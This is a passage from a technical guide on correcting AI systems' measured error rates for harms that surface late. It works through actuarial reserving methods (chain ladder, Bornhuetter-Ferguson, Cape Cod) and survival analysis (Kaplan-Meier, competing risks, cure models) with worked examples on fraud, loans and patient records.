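Measured precision falls in direct proportion to maturity, because the company counts each undiscovered fraud among the flagged payments as a false alarm. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* describes an example from Grab, a ride-hailing and payments company. Grab's method for finding card fraud had a precision of 17% when measured against incomplete police labels. After staff reviewed flagged users who had no label, the estimate rose to at least 87%. A manager who relied on the first figure might have switched off a system whose flags were usually correct.

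The recall in the table is correct only because the frauds that have surfaced are a fair sample of all frauds. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), a survey of methods for data in which only some positive cases are labeled, likewise says that an analyst can estimate recall under that assumption, but not precision. The assumption often fails. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* warns that early labels may not represent all outcomes, since some fraud is easier to detect and report. If the obvious frauds surface first and the model is good at catching those, its measured recall will be too high.

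In an accuracy figure, an undiscovered fraud counts as an error if the model flagged the payment and as a correct decision if it did not. Under the table's assumption, measured accuracy is therefore too low when the model catches more than half of the frauds and too high when it catches fewer than half. For a set of approvals with no flags, accuracy is one minus the error rate, so the dashboard in the running example would show 99.14% instead of 98%.

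*Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2017) reports experiments in which treating unlabelled cases as negative typically made classifiers look worse than they were, which errs on the side of caution. But the same treatment makes the harm rate among approvals look lower than it is.

If no fraud has surfaced yet in a short reporting period, such as a week, recall is zero divided by zero. Prati and de Faria (2026) point out in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* that software often fills the gap with 0 or 1, which puts artificial jumps in the chart. Leaving the period blank would be more accurate.

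### The average delay so far

The average delay of the harms an operator has seen so far is too short, because slow harms from recent decisions have not had time to appear. An operator that uses this average to judge how incomplete its data are will think they are more complete than they are.

In the steady example, the 518 known harms surfaced in month 2.6 on average, counting the month of approval as month one. The true average is at least month 4.4, even if all the remaining harms surface in month seven.

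Growth shortens the average observed delay further, since there are more recent decisions than old ones. With exponential delays, a true mean of *m* appears as *m*/(1 + *rm*). In the earlier case, where volume doubles every three months, a four-month mean would appear as 2.1 months. An operator that used 2.1 in the growth formula would correct its raw rate of 1.04% to only 1.5%, and still miss a quarter of the harm.

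Epidemiologists have to allow for outcomes that have not yet arrived. *Estimates of the severity of coronavirus disease 2019* gives a mean of 18.8 days from first symptoms to death, after correcting for the growth of the epidemic. The estimate used 24 early deaths in mainland China, and its 95% credible interval ran from 15.7 to 49.7 days. That sample was too small to rule out many patients dying much later.

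Harms discovered early may also differ in severity from those discovered later. Razakason and colleagues found that events with more deaths entered the conflict database sooner. If serious AI errors are also discovered first, the average loss per known harm will start too high and fall as smaller cases arrive.

### When information about people arrives late

An operator may know every outcome and still misjudge which groups bear the harm, because it does not yet know which group each person belongs to. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem in the records of 5.3 million adult patients from more than 1,000 US primary care practices. Race and ethnicity data reached the database late for 73% of the patients, and the delay was at least 60 days for more than half of all patients.

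The database kept every dated update, so Gosciak and colleagues could reconstruct what an analyst would have seen at the time. They took 1.78 million patients from the first quarter of 2018 and held their health outcomes fixed. Just after the quarter ended, race was recorded for only 59% of them. They calculated how common six diagnoses, tests and procedures were in each racial group, then did so again once everyone's race was known.

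The early figures were mostly too low, by 2.15 percentage points on average, because patients with late records tended to be older and less healthy. For a common diabetes blood test, the rate among Hispanic patients was 5.56 points too low. These errors distort the gap between two groups only when they differ between the groups. For hypertension, the early rate was 2.09 points too low for Black patients and 0.54 points too low for Hispanic patients, which changed the gap between them by about 1.5 points.

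Smaller areas had larger errors. Early data from Arkansas showed almost no difference in hypertension between Hispanic patients and Asian and Pacific Islander patients, but complete data showed a gap of more than five points. For individual practices, 13% of estimates were wrong by more than ten points. A national audit might therefore be roughly right even though many of the clinics that have to act on it receive misleading figures.

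Gosciak and colleagues then filled in the missing data with a standard method that estimates the probability of each race from a person's first name, surname and address. This reduced the average error in the groups' rates for all six outcomes, though sometimes only slightly. It significantly reduced the average error in the gaps between groups for only three. The method identified Hispanic patients well but American Indian and Alaska Native patients much less reliably, and it often overestimated how common outcomes were in minority groups.

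The study left out roughly 900,000 patients whose race never appeared in a usable form, so it measures only the effect of delay. Gosciak and colleagues recommend collecting the data sooner and recalculating old disparity figures as records fill in. They also warn that an organisation could exploit the delay, deliberately or not, to get a more favourable audit result.

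## Estimating recent error rates from the pattern of older decisions

Raw error rates for recent decisions are too low because some of the harm has not yet appeared. An operator can correct for this by using older cohorts of decisions to estimate what share of harms usually appears by a given age. If 10% normally appear in the first month, a month-old cohort with 20 known harms will probably end up with about 200.

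### The chain ladder

*From Chain-Ladder to Individual Claims Reserving* (Richman and Wüthrich, 2026) describes the *chain ladder* as the most widely used way to estimate unpaid claims outside life insurance. The method starts from a table with a row for each cohort and a column for each age. Each cell holds the number of that cohort's harms known by that age.

The table below uses the earlier example of 10,000 approvals a month, in the case where an update after month three raises the error rate from 2% to 4%. Newer cohorts have shorter rows, so the filled cells form a triangle.

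| Month of approval | Age 1 month | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 50 | 80 | 104 | 124 | 140 |
| 2 | 20 | 50 | 80 | 104 | 124 | |
| 3 | 20 | 50 | 80 | 104 | | |
| 4 | 40 | 100 | 160 | | | |
| 5 | 40 | 100 | | | | |
| 6 | 40 | | | | | |

The analyst first measures the growth from each age to the next. Five cohorts have reached the age of two months. Together they had 140 known harms at one month and 350 at two, so the growth factor is 350/140, or 2.5. The sixth cohort stays out of this calculation because it has no second month yet. In symbols, if *C*(*i*, *j*) is the number of harms known in cohort *i* at age *j*, the factor is

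*f*(*j*) = sum of *C*(*i*, *j* + 1) / sum of *C*(*i*, *j*)

where both sums cover only the cohorts that have reached age *j* + 1. The remaining factors are 1.6, 1.3, 1.19 and 1.13.

This triangle ends at six months, but the horizon is 12 months, so the operator needs older cohorts to estimate how many more harms appear by then. Suppose staff made the same kind of decisions before the AI system arrived, and known harms in their cohorts typically grew from 140 at six months to 200 at 12 months, a factor of 1.43. Without a record like that, the operator could estimate only a six-month error rate.

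Multiplying all six factors gives 10, so a cohort's known harms grow tenfold between one month and twelve months. Its maturity at one month is 1/10, or 10%. For a three-month-old cohort, the analyst multiplies only the last four factors, which gives 2.5 and a maturity of 40%. Dividing a cohort's known harms by its maturity gives the estimated total at twelve months.

| Month of approval | Known harms | Maturity | Estimated final harms | Estimated error rate |
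|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | 70% | 200 | 2% |
| 2 | 124 | 62% | 200 | 2% |
| 3 | 104 | 52% | 200 | 2% |
| 4 | 160 | 40% | 400 | 4% |
| 5 | 100 | 25% | 400 | 4% |
| 6 | 40 | 10% | 400 | 4% |

If the rate had stayed at 2%, the last three cohorts would have 80, 50 and 20 known harms, and the same division would give 200 for each. The growth factors are the same in both cases, because doubling every number in a row leaves the row's growth unchanged. The corrected figures show that the update doubled the error rate, although the dashboard in the earlier example made it look like an improvement of almost a fifth.

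The match is exact only because the example has no randomness. If the newest cohort happened to produce 46 reports instead of 40, the estimate would be 4.6%. Richman and Wüthrich set out the method's assumptions as the actuary Thomas Mack formulated them: cohorts develop independently, the expected count at the next age is the same fixed multiple of the current count for every cohort, and the variance of the next count is proportional to the current count. AI decisions can break the independence assumption, for example when one fraud ring exploits the same weakness for several months.

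Richman and Wüthrich also show that the analyst can skip the monthly steps and estimate the growth from each age straight to the final count, working from the oldest cohort to the newest. This gives the same answer, as two other researchers had already proved, and makes it easier to train a machine-learning model that predicts each claim's final cost from what is known so far. That model covers only reported claims, so it would not help an operator count harms that nobody has noticed.

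### Slow harm and slow reporting

The chain ladder treats the whole wait from the decision to the database as a single delay. Manufacturers often want to know how much of it is a product working normally before it fails, and how much is paperwork. Kalbfleisch, Lawless and Robinson (1991) developed a model of warranty claims that keeps the two apart. Applied to AI decisions, it has this form for each cohort and each age:

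expected harms in the data = decisions × harm rate at that age × share of such harms reported by now

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so statisticians call the model log-linear. The actual counts vary around the expected ones according to a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent, rare events.

Suppose an operator approves 10,000 applications in each of three months. Half of all harms are reported in the month they happen, 80% by the end of the next month and all of them by the end of the month after that. By the end of month three, 138 harms that happened within a month of approval have been reported. Dividing by 30,000 approvals gives 0.46%, which is too low because some harms haven't been reported yet. Reports are complete for the first month's approvals, 80% complete for the second's and half complete for the third's, so the 138 harms correspond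 to 10,000 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.5), or 23,000, approvals with complete reports. The corrected rate is 138 / 23,000, or 0.60%.

The analyst does the same for harms in each later month after approval, up to the horizon, then adds all the monthly rates together. The total is the expected number of harms per approval, which equals the horizon error rate if each approval can cause at most one harm.

Separating harm from reporting is most useful when reporting speeds up or slows down. If a bank clears a backlog of disputes, the sudden reports raise the chain ladder's estimate of the error rate. In the two-part model, the analyst can update the reporting shares without changing the harm rates. This requires the database to record separate dates for the harm and the report.

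Kalbfleisch and colleagues also provide standard errors for the forecasts and a way to adjust for counts that vary more than a Poisson distribution permits. This adjustment may well be necessary when forecasting AI harms, because a single fault can cause many harms at once.

Estimates may need to correct for more than reporting delay. *Data-driven framework for warranty claims forecasting with an application for automotive components* (2023) adjusts first for that delay, then for differences in build quality, the time cars wait before sale and the rush of claims before a warranty expires.

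### Why reported delays are too short

The reporting shares have to be estimated from past delays, but the delays seen so far are too short on average because the slowest recent cases have not been reported yet. Statisticians call this *right truncation*. It is worse than censoring, in which the analyst knows that the case exists.

Early AIDS researchers faced this problem. *Nonparametric Analysis of Truncated Survival-Data, with Application to AIDS* (Lagakos, Barraj and DeGruttola, 1988) uses data on people infected through contaminated blood transfusions. Nobody knew how many people had been infected. The data covered only those who had developed AIDS within a certain period, so a recently infected person appeared only if the disease had developed quickly. *Regression Models for Right Truncated Data with Applications to AIDS Incubation Times* (Kalbfleisch and Lawless, 1991) points out that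 the same problem arises whenever a case is discovered at the second of two events and the date of the first is looked up afterwards. An operator usually learns of a harmful decision this way, discovering the harm first and then looking up when the decision was made.

In the running example with a steady 2% error rate, the operator knows of 518 harms after six months, and 120 of them (23%) surfaced in the first month after approval. The true share is 10%. Using 23% as the newest cohort's maturity would scale its 20 known harms up to an estimated 86, an error rate of 0.86%, which is the same as the uncorrected rate on the dashboard.

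Lagakos and colleagues solved the problem by working backwards from the longest delay. At each step, the analyst uses only the cohorts old enough to show that delay:

- Only the first cohort is six months old. Of its 140 known harms, 124 had surfaced by five months (88.6%).
- Two cohorts are at least five months old. Of the 248 harms they had revealed by that age, 208 had surfaced by four months (83.9%).
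- The same calculation for the younger ages gives 240 of 312 (76.9%), 200 of 320 (62.5%) and 100 of 250 (40%).

Multiplying the five percentages gives 14.3%, the share of harms surfacing within six months that surface in the first month. Since 70% of all harms surface within six months, the share of all harms that surface in the first month is 14.3% × 70%, or 10%.

Each of these percentages is one divided by a growth factor from the chain ladder (for example, 1/2.5 is 40%). The chain ladder therefore already corrects for right truncation, as long as both sums in each factor cover the same cohorts. An analyst who estimates delays separately, perhaps for the warranty model, has to make the correction explicitly. Neither method can reveal a delay longer than the age of the oldest cohort.

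At each step the analyst asks whether each harm had surfaced a month earlier. *The analysis of delays in disease reporting* (1990) uses these yes-or-no answers to study delays with logistic regression, a standard tool for such outcomes. The analyst can then check whether delays differ by region or type of case.

Reporting delays often differ between kinds of event. Razakason and colleagues found that explosions and remote violence tended to enter the conflict database later than battles and protests. If an AI system causes two kinds of harm with different delays, a single curve will give the operator wrong estimates when the mix changes, so each large group needs its own triangle. Razakason and colleagues also had to exclude bulk uploads, in which the database's staff added many old events for a country on one day. A similar batch of old complaints would inflate the growth factors at the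 ages of those cases.

### Very young cohorts

At 10% maturity, each report adds ten harms to the chain ladder's estimate. This distorts the estimated error rate most in small cohorts. If a clinic's AI system makes 400 decisions a month and 2% are harmful, it causes eight harms, of which an average of 0.8 surface in the first month. The chain ladder estimates an error rate of 0% if no harm has surfaced, 2.5% if one has and 5% if two have.

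The *Bornhuetter-Ferguson method* limits these swings with a *prior*, an error rate that the operator expected before seeing the cohort's outcomes. It combines the harms already known with the number that the prior implies for the remaining time:

estimated harms = known harms + (1 − maturity) × prior rate × decisions

With a 2% prior, the estimates for the clinic are far more stable, at 1.8%, 2.05% and 2.3%. For the newest cohort in the running example, the formula gives 40 + 0.9 × 2% × 10,000 = 220 harms, an error rate of 2.2%, compared with 4% from the chain ladder. The Bornhuetter-Ferguson estimate is also a weighted average of the chain ladder's estimate and the prior, with the cohort's maturity as the weight on the chain ladder's estimate: 10% × 4% + 90% × 2% = 2.2%.

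For a cohort of 10,000 approvals, an estimate of 2.2% is probably too cautious. If the true rate were 2% and harms surfaced at their usual pace, the operator would expect about 20 reports in the first month. Chance alone would produce 40 or more only about once in 20,000 months, so either the error rate or the speed at which harms surface has almost certainly changed. The chain ladder attributes the whole surplus to the error rate, while the Bornhuetter-Ferguson method assumes that the remaining harms will arrive as if nothing had changed.

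If the rate has doubled, the Bornhuetter-Ferguson estimate for this cohort will rise slowly, to 2.5% after two months, 2.8% after three and 3.4% after six. A manager who planned to act at 3% would wait until the fourth month.

The choice of method depends on which assumptions the operator trusts more. *A new perspective from a Dirichlet model for forecasting outstanding liabilities* (2019) notes that the chain ladder is valid only if the insurer's operations are stable, and that the Bornhuetter-Ferguson method is less affected by operational changes when its prior comes from external data. But the prior can also be wrong, and a young cohort provides little evidence to correct it.

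Richman and Wüthrich (2026), in *A Note on the Generalized Cape Cod Reserving Method*, add that the prior should be independent of the observed claims. Insurers usually take it from their planning or pricing. If an AI operator used the supplier's promised error rate as the prior, every young cohort would appear close to that rate, however many errors the system was making. A figure from a trial with complete follow-up would be safer.

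### Pooling cohorts by maturity

The *Cape Cod method*, which the actuary Hans Bühlmann presented at a summer school in 1983, calculates the prior from the operator's own data. It pools all the cohorts and counts each one in proportion to its maturity:

pooled rate = all known harms / sum of (decisions × maturity)

In the running example, the six maturities add up to 2.59, so the 60,000 approvals count as 25,900 mature ones. If the rate stays at 2%, the operator has 518 known harms, and the pooled rate is 518/25,900, or 2%. The method then uses this pooled rate as the prior in the Bornhuetter-Ferguson formula. One unusual month has little influence, because the pooled rate is based on 518 harms instead of 20.

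Pooling works less well after the update. The pooled rate becomes 668/25,900, or 2.6%, which matches neither version's error rate. Applying it to the newest cohort gives an estimate of 2.7%. Pooling only the three cohorts that the new version decided gives 300/7,500, or 4%. An operator that knows when it changed the model should therefore pool each version's cohorts separately.

Unannounced changes, such as a new type of fraud, are harder to handle because there is no obvious place to divide the data. The *generalised Cape Cod method* gives cohorts less weight the further they are from the one being estimated. If the weight halves with each month of distance, the prior for the newest cohort is 3.4% and its estimate is 3.5%. Richman and Wüthrich show that this method ranges from the ordinary Cape Cod method, when distance doesn't reduce the weight, to the chain ladder, when all the weight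 is on the cohort being estimated.

*Conditional Prediction for Macro-Level Claims Reserving* (2026) treats the chain ladder, Bornhuetter-Ferguson and Cape Cod as one family of methods. With the chain ladder, the analyst assumes almost nothing about a cohort's final total before seeing its data. With Bornhuetter-Ferguson, the analyst assumes a definite figure, and with Cape Cod, a figure shared with other cohorts. In all three, the share of harm already observed determines how much weight the cohort's own data get.

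### How well the correction works on real data

Yin, Amoaba and colleagues, in *Drift or Immaturity?*, tested these methods on four large sets of records. They took the data as of past dates, estimated the final rates of cohorts that were young at the time, and compared the estimates with what happened later. One set covers 4.2 million US mortgages, with default within seven years as the outcome. Another covers 1.9 million patent applications, with a grant within six years as the outcome, which is similarly delayed though not a harm.

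They then repeated the study on 1.4 million small-business loans and 3.9 million federal civil cases. The outcomes were whether a loan was written off within six years and whether a case settled within three. Before downloading the data, they fixed their methods and tests and published a time-stamped plan. This makes the replication stronger evidence than the results from the first two datasets, where they made many choices after they had the data.

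The table shows each method's typical error as a percentage of the true rate. The Bornhuetter-Ferguson prior is the rate of the most recent mature cohort. The hazard model comes from survival analysis, which the next section explains.

| Method | Mortgages, 2006–2012 | Mortgages, 2013–2018 | Patents | Small-business loans | Civil cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes known so far | 68% | 55% | 51% | 61% | 31.5% |
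| Chain ladder | 59% | 35% | 26% | 34% | 3.6% |
| Bornhuetter-Ferguson | 62% | 314% | 10% | 28% | 3.5% |
| Cape Cod | 69% | 233% | 9% | 36% | 2.8% |
| Hazard model | 51% | 17% | 3.4% | 19% | 2.0% |

The chain ladder was more accurate than the uncorrected figures in every case, but its errors were still large for loans. If an estimate of 2% is wrong by a third, the true rate could be 1.5% or 3%. The Bornhuetter-Ferguson and Cape Cod methods did well on patents, where old cohorts were a fair guide to new ones. They did badly on mortgages after 2012 because they used default rates from the housing crisis to predict defaults on much safer loans. In the replication, neither differed significantly from the chain ladder. The hazard model had the lowest error in every column, although for mortgages it also used more information, such as the borrower's credit score.

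Yin and colleagues also used maturity to correct a model's training labels. Their method treats the label of a loan with no default so far as unknown instead of good, and uses the cohort's maturity as the probability that a default would already have appeared. In the replication, models trained this way had 73% less error in their predicted cohort rates for small-business loans, and 91% less for civil cases, than models trained on provisional labels. Yin and colleagues call this comparison a low bar.

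For mortgages, corrected labels cut the error by more than half after 2012. During the crisis of 2006 to 2012, when the improvement mattered most, they cut it by only 18% to 42%, depending on the correction, and the predicted default rates remained too low. Older loans could be used to estimate how quickly defaults usually appear, but not to predict that house prices were about to fall.

Correcting each cohort's rate also did little to improve the ranking of loans within that cohort. If one kind of borrower defaults later than another, a model trained on young loans will still underestimate the risk of the group that defaults later. A correction that gave each loan its own maturity, based on features such as the credit score, did not solve this problem in a test specified in advance.

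Maturity also affects how many past cohorts an operator should pool. Some automatic rules keep adding older cohorts until they differ from the newer ones by more than chance would explain. With provisional labels, older cohorts always look different because more of their harm has surfaced. On mortgages with 200,000 loans a year, such a rule kept only the youngest cohort and had a typical error of 90%. With 10,000 loans a year the error was 79%, so more data made the rule less accurate. With rates divided by maturity, the rule kept nearly three cohorts on average and the error fell to 50%.

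Each estimate also needs a margin of error. Yin and colleagues measured how wrong their most elaborate method had been for older cohorts when they were the same age, then chose a range wide enough to include the true rate 90% of the time if the method's future errors resembled its past ones. The ranges contained the true rate for all 39 mortgage cohorts tested, but for only 19 of 22 patent cohorts (86%), 54 of 61 small-business loan cohorts (89%) and 44 of 57 civil-case cohorts (77%). Reaching 90% for civil cases would have required doubling the margin on the logarithmic scale they used. An operator should therefore treat the width of such a range as the minimum uncertainty, especially after a change in the system or its customers.

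### When harms surface faster or slower

All these corrections assume that harms from new decisions surface at the same pace as harms from old ones. Suppose the operator in the running example never installed a worse model, and the error rate is still 2%. In month six it introduces an alert that helps customers notice problems sooner, so 20% of harms surface in the first month instead of 10%. The newest cohort has 40 known harms, and the chain ladder again gives 4%, but this time the Bornhuetter-Ferguson figure of 2.2% is nearly right.

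Yin and colleagues calculated the size of this error for a case with a seven-year horizon. In this case, half of all eventual harms appear within five years, and the operator has watched a new cohort for two years. If harms in that cohort surface 30% faster than before, the chain ladder overstates its error rate by 19%. Any true improvement smaller than 16% would then look like a deterioration. If harms surface more slowly, the estimate is too low.

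The new cohort's speed is hard to measure from its own early data. In principle, speed can be distinguished from the error rate, because a higher error rate raises the whole curve of known harms, while a higher speed compresses it in time. But the start of the curve looks almost the same either way. In this example, harms at first accumulate roughly in proportion to time to the power of 1.5, so a 30% higher speed multiplies the early count by 1.3 to the power of 1.5, or 1.48, as does a 48% higher error rate. The two curves separate only later, when the faster cohort has fewer harms left to appear.

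Yin and colleagues found that after two years, an analyst would need 58 times more data to estimate the error rate as precisely as if the speed at which harm appears were known. After four years, the analyst would need 3.8 times more. The factor depends mainly on the cohort's maturity and the shape of the early curve. It does not shrink as the cohort gets larger, so even a bank with millions of decisions would need the same multiple of its data.

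Patent applications filed between 2004 and 2008 waited longer for a decision than earlier ones, and later the process sped up. The chain ladder predicted too few grants during the slow period and too many afterwards. The team tried a method that gave each cohort its own speed, based partly on the speeds of the cohorts just before it. This reduced the errors once the faster pace had lasted for several years, but increased them around the turning point in 2011 and 2012. Overall, using individual speeds did not significantly improve the estimates in any of the four sets of records, although the results for the civil cases are consistent with a gain of 15%.

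Adding economic data also had mixed results. House prices and unemployment cut the chain ladder's error on the mortgage estimates almost in half. In the replication, adding similar outside data increased the error by 13% for small-business loans and 17% for civil cases.

When the pattern changes, insurers often calculate the growth factors from recent years only. Wüthrich (2026), in *Exponential Seniority Weighting Chain-Ladder Reserving*, objects that this discards useful data, and that needing to exclude older years shows that the model's assumptions are wrong. Wüthrich instead keeps every observation but multiplies its weight by a constant *q*, between 0 and 1, for each year further back. Setting *q* = 1 gives the ordinary chain ladder.

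Giving recent data more weight helps only with changes that already appear in the triangle. In the alert example, no cohort with the alert has reached its second month, so no growth factor reflects it. But the operator knows when it introduced the alert, so it can mark the affected cohorts, rely more on a prior for them, and check the dates of harm and report to see whether only the reporting has become faster.

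### Testing the method on past snapshots

An operator can find out how far off its estimates are likely to be by running the snapshot test described earlier, with growth factors calculated only from the data available at the time. Repeating the test for many past dates gives a typical error for each age. For example, the operator may find that its estimates are too unreliable to use at one month but usually within a fifth of the final rate at three months.

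The test should include simple methods, because the model that best fits the existing data may not predict best. Yin and colleagues examined mortgages at 13 dates. A model that gave each cohort its own speed did better on a standard statistical measure of fit at all 13, but it predicted better in tests on earlier snapshots at only 4 of the 12 dates where such a test was possible.

Information from the future can easily leak into such a test. In the mortgage records, a loan's recorded age resets to zero when the lender modifies its terms, so some later defaults seemed to have happened before the snapshot, which made the methods look better than they were. After AI agents found this in an audit, the team counted each loan's age from the first payment, and the chain ladder's typical error for the crisis years rose from 44% to 59%. The team also rebuilt the past snapshots from today's records,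 so the measured errors may still be smaller than an operator would have seen at the time.

Tests of these methods, like the methods themselves, rely on older cohorts because only those have final outcomes. They can therefore show how well a method worked during earlier changes, but not during one that has just begun.

A quicker check is to compare next month's count with the forecasts. For the newest cohort in the running example, the chain ladder predicts that the 40 known harms will grow to 100 by the end of the second month. The Bornhuetter-Ferguson method with a 2% prior predicts 70. If either forecast is right, the actual count would rarely differ from it by more than about 15 through chance, so the count should help distinguish between them. A count near 70 would suggest that the first month was unusual and that the error rate is still about 2%. A count near 100 would show that the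 change is continuing, but either a doubled error rate or harms that keep surfacing about twice as fast could explain it.

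## Survival analysis for harms that may never happen

The chain ladder uses cohort totals, so it cannot distinguish a loan still running from one the borrower repaid in the second month. This matters little while borrowers repay early at the usual pace. But if interest rates fall and many more borrowers refinance, fewer loans can still default, and growth factors from older cohorts will predict too many defaults. Survival analysis instead uses the record of each decision, and counts the decision only for as long as the operator could have seen it cause harm.

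Individual records also supply exact ages. Loans approved on 1 March and 31 March belong to the same monthly cohort, although the first has had a month longer to default. In *Drift or Immaturity?*, using exact ages cut the chain ladder's typical error on patents from 26% to 13%, but it made almost no difference on mortgages. Each cohort in that study covered a year, so an operator with monthly cohorts would probably gain less.

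### Hazards and the Kaplan-Meier estimator

A decision is *at risk* while it could still cause a harm. The *hazard* is the chance that an at-risk decision causes a harm in the next month.

Suppose a lender has granted ten loans on different dates. Three defaulted, after three, five and eight months. Four are still running at four, six, seven and nine months, and three have passed 12 months without a default. With provisional labels, the default rate is three in ten, or 30%, which is too low. Counting only the finished loans gives three in six, or 50%, which is too high.

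The *Kaplan-Meier estimator* uses every loan for as long as the lender has observed it. At each loan age when defaults occur, the analyst divides the number of defaults by the number of loans still at risk.

| Age in months | Loans at risk | Defaults | Share that get past this age | Share with no default so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 5 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 79% |
| 8 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 63% |

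The estimated 12-month default rate is therefore 37%. In symbols, if *d* harms occur at an age when *r* decisions are at risk, the share still free of harm at age *t* is

*S*(*t*) = product of (1 − *d*/*r*) over all harm ages up to *t*

The number at risk drops from ten to eight because one loan defaulted and the lender has followed another for only four months. *Using interpretable survival analysis to assess hospital length of stay* warns that an analyst must subtract both kinds of case.

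A cruder method divides the three defaults by the 78 months that the ten loans spent at risk, which gives a hazard of 3.8% a month. If the hazard were the same at every age, the 12-month default rate would be 1 − exp(−12 × 3/78), which is also 37%. This matches the Kaplan-Meier estimate by luck, but the Kaplan-Meier estimate remains valid when the risk changes with age.

The curve is least reliable at its right-hand end, where few cases remain. *Practical guidance for collecting reproducible time-to-event endpoints in retrospective observational oncology studies* recommends printing the number at risk under the chart and, as a rule of thumb, ending the chart once any group has fewer than five patients left. By that rule, the lender's chart would stop at eight months. A bank with thousands of loans can have the same problem when it evaluates the first few decisions of a new model version.

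### Competing exits

Now suppose that the loans last seen at four and seven months ended because the borrowers repaid them, so they can no longer default. If the analyst still treats them as censored, the calculation assumes that they would have gone on to default at the same rate as the rest. *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* explains that researchers have interpreted such an estimate as the probability of harm in an ideal world where the other events do not exist. But the lender wants to know how many defaults to expect when some borrowers repay early.

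The difference can be large. Take a constant harm hazard *h* of 1% a month and an exit hazard *e* of 5%. The share of decisions that cause harm within *t* months is

*h*/(*h* + *e*) × (1 − exp(−(*h* + *e*)*t*))

This gives 8.6% over 12 months. Treating the exits as ordinary censoring gives 1 − exp(−0.12), or 11.3%, which is almost a third too high.

The remedy is the *Aalen-Johansen estimator*, the version of Kaplan-Meier for competing exits. At each age, the analyst multiplies the share of decisions still open by the share of those at risk that cause harm, then adds up the results:

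harm rate by age *t* = sum of (share still open just before each harm age) × *d*/*r*

The ten loans then give:

| Age in months | Event | Loans at risk | Share still open before | Added to the default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Default | 10 | 100% | 10% |
| 4 | Repayment | 9 | 90% | 0% |
| 5 | Default | 8 | 80% | 10% |
| 7 | Repayment | 6 | 70% | 0% |
| 8 | Default | 5 | 58.3% | 11.7% |

The 12-month default rate is 32% instead of 37%. The other 68% includes loans that are still running without trouble, but *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* points out that this remainder also includes cases that had the competing event first.

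A change in exits can also look like a change in the AI system. If falling interest rates double the exit hazard to 10% a month, the horizon error rate drops from 8.6% to 6.7%, although open loans default as often as before. The operator should watch the default and exit hazards as well as the horizon error rate.

Some managers may want to know what the harm rate would be if nobody exited, perhaps to compare two markets with different repayment habits. Unlike the Aalen-Johansen estimate, that rate requires exits to be independent of the harm, an assumption that *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* calls untestable. It is doubtful for loans, since the borrowers who refinance are often the ones another lender was willing to accept.

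### A monthly model for individual decisions

An analyst can fit a *discrete-time hazard model* to compare model versions or adjust for a recession. The hazard model in the previous section, which had lower errors than the chain ladder, was one.

The analyst first splits each decision into one row per month. A loan that defaults in its fifth month supplies four rows marked "still open" and one marked "default". A loan that is still running supplies rows up to the snapshot and then stops. A regression for three possible outcomes then estimates the chance of each in a given month:

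log(chance of harm / chance of staying open) = age effect + version effect + calendar effect + case features

A second equation of the same form models exits. The calendar effect represents that month's conditions, such as unemployment, and the case features might include the borrower's income.

To estimate a horizon error rate, the analyst adds up each decision's chance of harm month by month. With monthly chances of 1% for harm and 5% for exit, the first month adds 1% and leaves 94% of the decisions open. The second month adds 1% of that 94%, or 0.94%, and the third adds 0.88%. After 12 months the total is 8.7%, slightly above the earlier continuous-time figure of 8.6%. For a loan already open for three months, the calculation starts at month four. The cohort's estimated horizon error rate is the average across all its decisions, with known harms counted as 100% and completed exits as 0%.

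The version effect compares the monthly risk from two versions at the same age, under the same conditions and for cases with the same features. If a new version doubles the monthly risk to 2%, the horizon error rate rises from 8.7% to 16.6%, which is slightly less than double because the extra harms leave fewer decisions open.

If the lender switched versions on 1 July, the version effect in that comparison also includes any other change in applicants after that date. Adding calendar effects to the model only partly solves this, because a loan's calendar date is always its approval date plus its age, and no model can separate steady trends in all three without outside assumptions. A lender could avoid the problem by running both versions at the same time and randomly assigning applications between them.

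The second weakness comes from adjusting for case features. If a new version is worse because it approves people with weaker credit records, adjusting for credit records will hide that fault. The adjusted figure shows whether similar borrowers default more often under the new version. For a system that chooses borrowers, the unadjusted figure is closer to what the lender needs, as long as the same kinds of people are applying.

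Forecasts also depend on unknown future conditions. The hazard model's mortgage errors in the previous section, 51% for 2006 to 2012 and 17% for the calmer years afterwards, came from forecasts in which house prices and unemployment continued on their recent path. When Yin and colleagues gave the model the actual later figures, the errors fell to 15% and 14%. A hazard model for individual loans that left out economic conditions had errors of 71% and 144% in the two periods, worse than those of a model trained on provisional labels.

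The analyst should also check that a calendar measure does not contain the outcome. Yin and colleagues used the number of undecided patent applications, then realised that it included the applications whose outcomes they were predicting. When those applications were excluded, the measure no longer improved the estimates significantly. An AI operator would make the same mistake if it used its number of open complaints to predict harm.

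### Cure models and sufficient follow-up

Fraud differs from default in one respect. A stolen card was already stolen when the system approved the payment, and a genuine payment will never become fraudulent, however long the operator waits. *Cure models* suit such cases because they separate whether a harm will come from when it will appear. The name comes from medicine, where some patients are cured and the rest will eventually relapse. If *p* is the share of decisions that will never cause harm, and *S*₀(*t*) is the share of the harmful ones that have not yet surfaced at age *t*, then

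share with no known harm at age *t* = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *S*₀(*t*)

Engineers call the same idea a *limited failure population*. *Reliability Analysis of Limited Failure One-Shot Devices* credits it to William Meeker, who studied integrated circuits. Most of the circuits had almost no chance of failing during their useful life, but a few had hidden defects that appeared only after long use.

Recent data rarely contain enough information to separate the two parts. The table gives the expected number of known harms among 10,000 payments in two cases, with exponentially distributed delays.

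| Months since approval | 2% harmful, mean delay 4 months | 4% harmful, mean delay 9.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | 40 |
| 2 | 79 | 76 |
| 3 | 106 | 108 |
| 12 | 190 | 287 |
| 24 | 200 | 368 |

After three months the two counts differ by two, while chance alone typically moves either by about ten. An operator with only these data could not tell which system it had, even though one is twice as harmful.

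Meeker worked out in 1987 how precisely an analyst can estimate the defective share at each stage of a test. According to Yin and colleagues, Meeker found that when few defective units have failed, many combinations of defective share and failure speed fit the data almost equally well, and warned that estimates are imprecise until about 80% of the defective units have failed. The first system in the table would reach that point after 6.5 months and the second after 15 months.

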